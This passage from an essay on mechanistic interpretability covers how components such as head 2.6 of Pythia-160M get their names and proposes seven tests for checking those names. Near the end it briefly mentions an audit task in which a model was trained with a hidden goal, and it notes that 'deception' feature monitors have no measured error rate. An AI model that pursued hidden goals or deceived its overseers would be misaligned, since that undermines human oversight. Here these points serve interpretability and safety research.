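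The name came from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, who traced the IOI circuit and others through the training of the Pythia models. They describe a previous-token score that averages a head's attention to the preceding token. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, writes the same measure as

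score = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), summed over positions i from 2 to n

where A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the token before it. Very different heads can get the same score. Suppose one head gives the previous token a weight of 0.90 at 42% of positions and 0.05 elsewhere, while another gives it 0.41 everywhere and spreads the rest thinly. Both score about 0.41. But the previous token ranks first at 42% of positions for one head and at every position for the other.

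The threshold for a name can vary too. Tigges and colleagues called a head in Pythia a name mover if it affected the answer and its copying score exceeded 10%. They took the copying score from Wang and colleagues. In that earlier work on GPT-2 Small, the three Name Movers scored above 95%, and an average head scored less than 20%. A head in Pythia could therefore qualify with a score that would have been unremarkable in GPT-2 Small. The Pythia heads may have scored far above the minimum, however, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary.

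Haklay and colleagues propose a check that does not depend on published names. If two heads do the same thing, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped the QK matrices and the OV matrices of each pair separately and used the average change as the distance between the two heads. This distance can show that two heads belong in the same class, but not what to call them. They then measured whether heads are closer to their own class than to other classes, on a scale from −1 to 1. In five circuits, the published classes scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The published classes are clearly better than chance, but in the circuit that scored 0.02, heads are barely closer to their own class than to others.

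### Proposed standards

Several groups have proposed standards for such claims. Joshi and colleagues classify claims by what they assert, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder: association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (would changing A have changed B in this particular case?). Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. They apply this to the common methods roughly as follows.

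| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads a concept from the activations | The information is present | Whether the model computes with it |
| A label predicts when a feature is active in new text | The label separates active from inactive cases | Whether the feature has the causal role that the label suggests |
| Removing a circuit changes the behaviour | That removal has an effect on the tested prompts | Whether other circuits could produce the same behaviour |
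| Steering along a direction changes the behaviour | The direction gives some control | Whether the model itself uses the direction to represent the concept |
| An autoencoder rebuilds activations from a few features | One sparse description fits | Whether equally good descriptions exist |

One part of this standard seems too strict. Joshi and colleagues put the claim that a component was necessary for a particular answer on the top rung, where they think claims are mostly impossible to verify. But researchers can run a network twice on the same prompt, once with the component and once without it, whereas nobody can go back and withhold a drug from a patient who recovered after taking it. Researchers still have to choose what replaces the component and whether to let later layers change in response, and they should report both choices.

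Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, object that many studies stop after locating a component with a causal effect. They want researchers to start by defining the ability exactly. Recalling a fact, for instance, means supplying the missing attribute ("Paris") for a subject ("France") and a relation ("capital"). Researchers should then propose an algorithm, break it into basic operations, and look for parts of the network that could carry these out. They also call for severe tests, which a wrong account would probably fail, and want researchers to ask how likely any method is to reveal that a supposed mechanism is absent.

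Hu and colleagues propose principles that cover similar questions in sequence. Researchers ask whether a neuron, a head or a larger group is the right thing to study, whether the model uses the information it represents, what operation a component performs, how components depend on one another, and what stays the same across conditions. Hu and colleagues illustrate dependence with an experiment in which a region on each side of the brain was active while mice prepared a movement during a delay. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, neither recovered before the delay ended. Each side could apparently restore the other, which silencing only one side would not have revealed.

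Lan and colleagues are most concerned with what happens after publication. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right. They propose a public platform for replications, failed experiments and corrections, with software that tracks which claims depend on which. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the platform would warn everyone following a claim based on it. It could send the same kind of warning when someone revises the name of a head.

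These groups agree that correlations are not enough and that researchers must consider other explanations, but they disagree about how fixed the rules should be. Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists: authors would say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy behind it, number its assumptions, test or stress-test them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Lan and colleagues prefer minimal guidelines that change with experience, and warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Hu and colleagues reject a static checklist because later results may show that the researchers had been studying the wrong kind of component.

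Researchers also differ on whether a network has one correct set of parts to name. Lin and Liu consider it a problem for studies of sparse autoencoders that the features may not be the model's own. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a single correct division exists. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and which level matters most depends on what they want to explain. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This standard allows several good names for overlapping parts, but it does not excuse a name that leads to poor predictions.

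### Seven tests in order

These proposals and the errors that experimenters have documented suggest the following sequence of tests for a single name, though none of the proposals sets one out. The sequence starts with the observations that take the least work.

1. *Measure base rates.* Run the model on a large and varied sample of text. Count how often the signature appears when the named function is at work and how often it appears otherwise, which gives the Bayes factor. A component that is often active without the function probably needs a broader name. If it shows the signature only in certain texts, the name should mention them.

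2. *State rival names in advance.* Write down a broader account, a narrower one and a mundane one, such as a response to a single word, along with what each predicts. Researchers who wait until they have the results can nearly always find a name that fits. If no practical experiment separates two of the names, the published name should be vague enough to cover both.

3. *Damage the component selectively.* Replace its output with its output on a matched text. Compare the loss on the named task with the loss on other tasks, and with the effect of replacing similar components in the same layers. If other tasks suffer as much, the name should not mention this one. If no task suffers, the component may be unimportant or later layers may have compensated, so researchers should measure its direct effect before they drop the name.

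4. *Predict intermediate effects.* Hu and colleagues recommend saying beforehand where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay nearly the same. If the output changes but these quantities do not change as predicted, the component works by some other route. Researchers can then keep a name for its effect but not for its role.

5. *Transfer the activation, with matched controls.* Insert the component's activation into a prompt where the proposed function predicts a different answer. Quirke's four tests ended with a transfer of this kind, and his controls kept either the computation or the answer the same. If the controls change the output just as much, the activation carries general information about its source, and a name for a specific operation has lost its support.

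6. *Repeat the search on random networks.* Apply the same search and scoring to copies of the model with random weights. If the copies yield equally convincing components, the name may still describe what activates the component, but it is not evidence of anything the model learned.

7. *Use new data.* Test the name on texts and wordings that played no part in choosing it, and on other training runs if the claim is meant to be general. A name that fails applies only to the original conditions. These can include a moment in training. Tigges and colleagues found that head 4.6 of Pythia-160M began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion.

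A name has to pass only the tests for what it asserts. "Attends to the previous token" has to pass the tests for base rates and new data. "Lowers the logits of names" also has to pass the test for selective damage, and a name for an operation has to pass all seven tests. When a name fails, researchers have to return to the list of rivals and test the replacement on data that did not suggest it.

### The tests applied to head 2.6

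In the IOI sentence about Mary and John, a previous-token head marks "went" as the word after the first "John", which lets an induction head at the second "John" find it. Calling head 2.6 a previous-token head therefore suggests that it does this marking as well as attending to the previous token, but most of the tests for the marking are missing.

| Test | Status for head 2.6 | Result, or what is missing |
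|---|---|---|
| Base rates | Partly done | The previous token ranks first in 42% of 150 examples; the same count for other heads is missing |
| Rival names | Not done in advance | The agent lists several hypotheses per round, but only after seeing results |
| Selective damage | Partly done | Tigges and colleagues selected heads by their effect on the IOI task; a comparison with other tasks is missing |
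| Intermediate effects | Apparently not done | The effect on the induction heads' attention is missing |
| Transfer | Apparently not done | An exchange of names, with controls, is missing |
| Random networks | Done for the attention pattern in Pythia models, not for this head | The pattern appears only with training |
| New data | Partly done | The Pile examples weaken the name |

The result for random networks comes from Trott, who measured attention to the previous token in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, including Pythia-160M. The runs used the same training data but different random seeds, which changed chance details such as the starting weights. The measurements began before any training, and strong attention to the previous token emerged only after roughly 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. Training evidently produces such heads reliably. But Trott followed the strongest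 head in each network, which need not be head 2.6. Trott also calls the attention pattern necessary but not sufficient for the function. And head 2.6 in one training run need not correspond to head 2.6 in another, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

Both missing interventions are practical. For the intermediate effect, researchers could replace the head's output at "went" with its output from a sentence that has "Tom" instead of the first "John". If the head has the role it is named for, the induction heads at the second "John" should attend less to "went". For the transfer, they could make the same replacement in a sentence where "Tom" appears later. The induction heads at "Tom" should now attend to "went", although the word before "went" is still "John". As a control, they could insert the head's output from a sentence with "Paul" in place of the first "John", which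 should not have this effect. A failed transfer would not be decisive, because other heads may carry the same information and outweigh this one.

Comparing the 63 examples in which the previous token ranked first with the 87 in which it did not would take even less work. If the head attends two or three tokens back in most of the 87, "recent-token head" would be a better name. If the 63 are mostly cases where a word is split into several tokens, the name should mention split words. Head 2.6 may still act as a previous-token head in IOI sentences, but the present evidence does not support the name for text in general.

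### Labels that only have to work

Researchers can't run seven tests on each of 34 million features, and for some purposes they don't need to. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Neel Nanda and colleagues argue in their 2025 essay *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that researchers can do important safety work without fully understanding mechanisms. They recommend choosing tasks that researchers can measure on current models and that resemble the problems they expect with future ones.

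In one such task, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and teams that did not know the goal had to discover it. A feature label that leads a team to the goal is useful whatever the feature's role, because the organisers can check the team's answer. Similarly, if amplifying a direction makes a model refuse harmful requests without changing its other answers, a developer may not need to know whether the model normally uses that direction.

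Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a substitute task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail on the real problem. They cite probes, built on SAE features, that stopped working when the kind of text changed. Lan and colleagues add that "it steers well" is a claim that needs a definition and a representative test. Both objections are sound, but they apply to using a label beyond the conditions in which it was tested. Within those conditions, the pragmatic argument holds, and the tests a label needs depend on its use.

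| Use of the label | What the user needs to know | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ideas to investigate | Whether the idea itself turns out to be right | None for the label |
| Steering a model | The effect and side effects at the strength used | Steering trials on several tasks, and new data |
| Monitoring for a known problem | How often the monitor misses cases and raises false alarms | Base rates and new data |
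| Explaining how a model reaches an answer | The component's role | All seven |
| Predicting behaviour in conditions nobody has tested | The component's role, and whether it stays the same in those conditions | All seven, with new data as close as possible to those conditions |

The pragmatic argument applies to monitoring only when developers can measure a monitor's errors. A developer who wants to detect invented facts can check the monitor's warnings against reference works and count its errors, so the role of the underlying feature hardly matters. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have reliable examples of strategic deception for such a count. If so, a developer who treats an inactive "deception" feature as a sign that the model is not deceiving anyone is relying on the feature's name, because there is no measured error rate to rely on instead.
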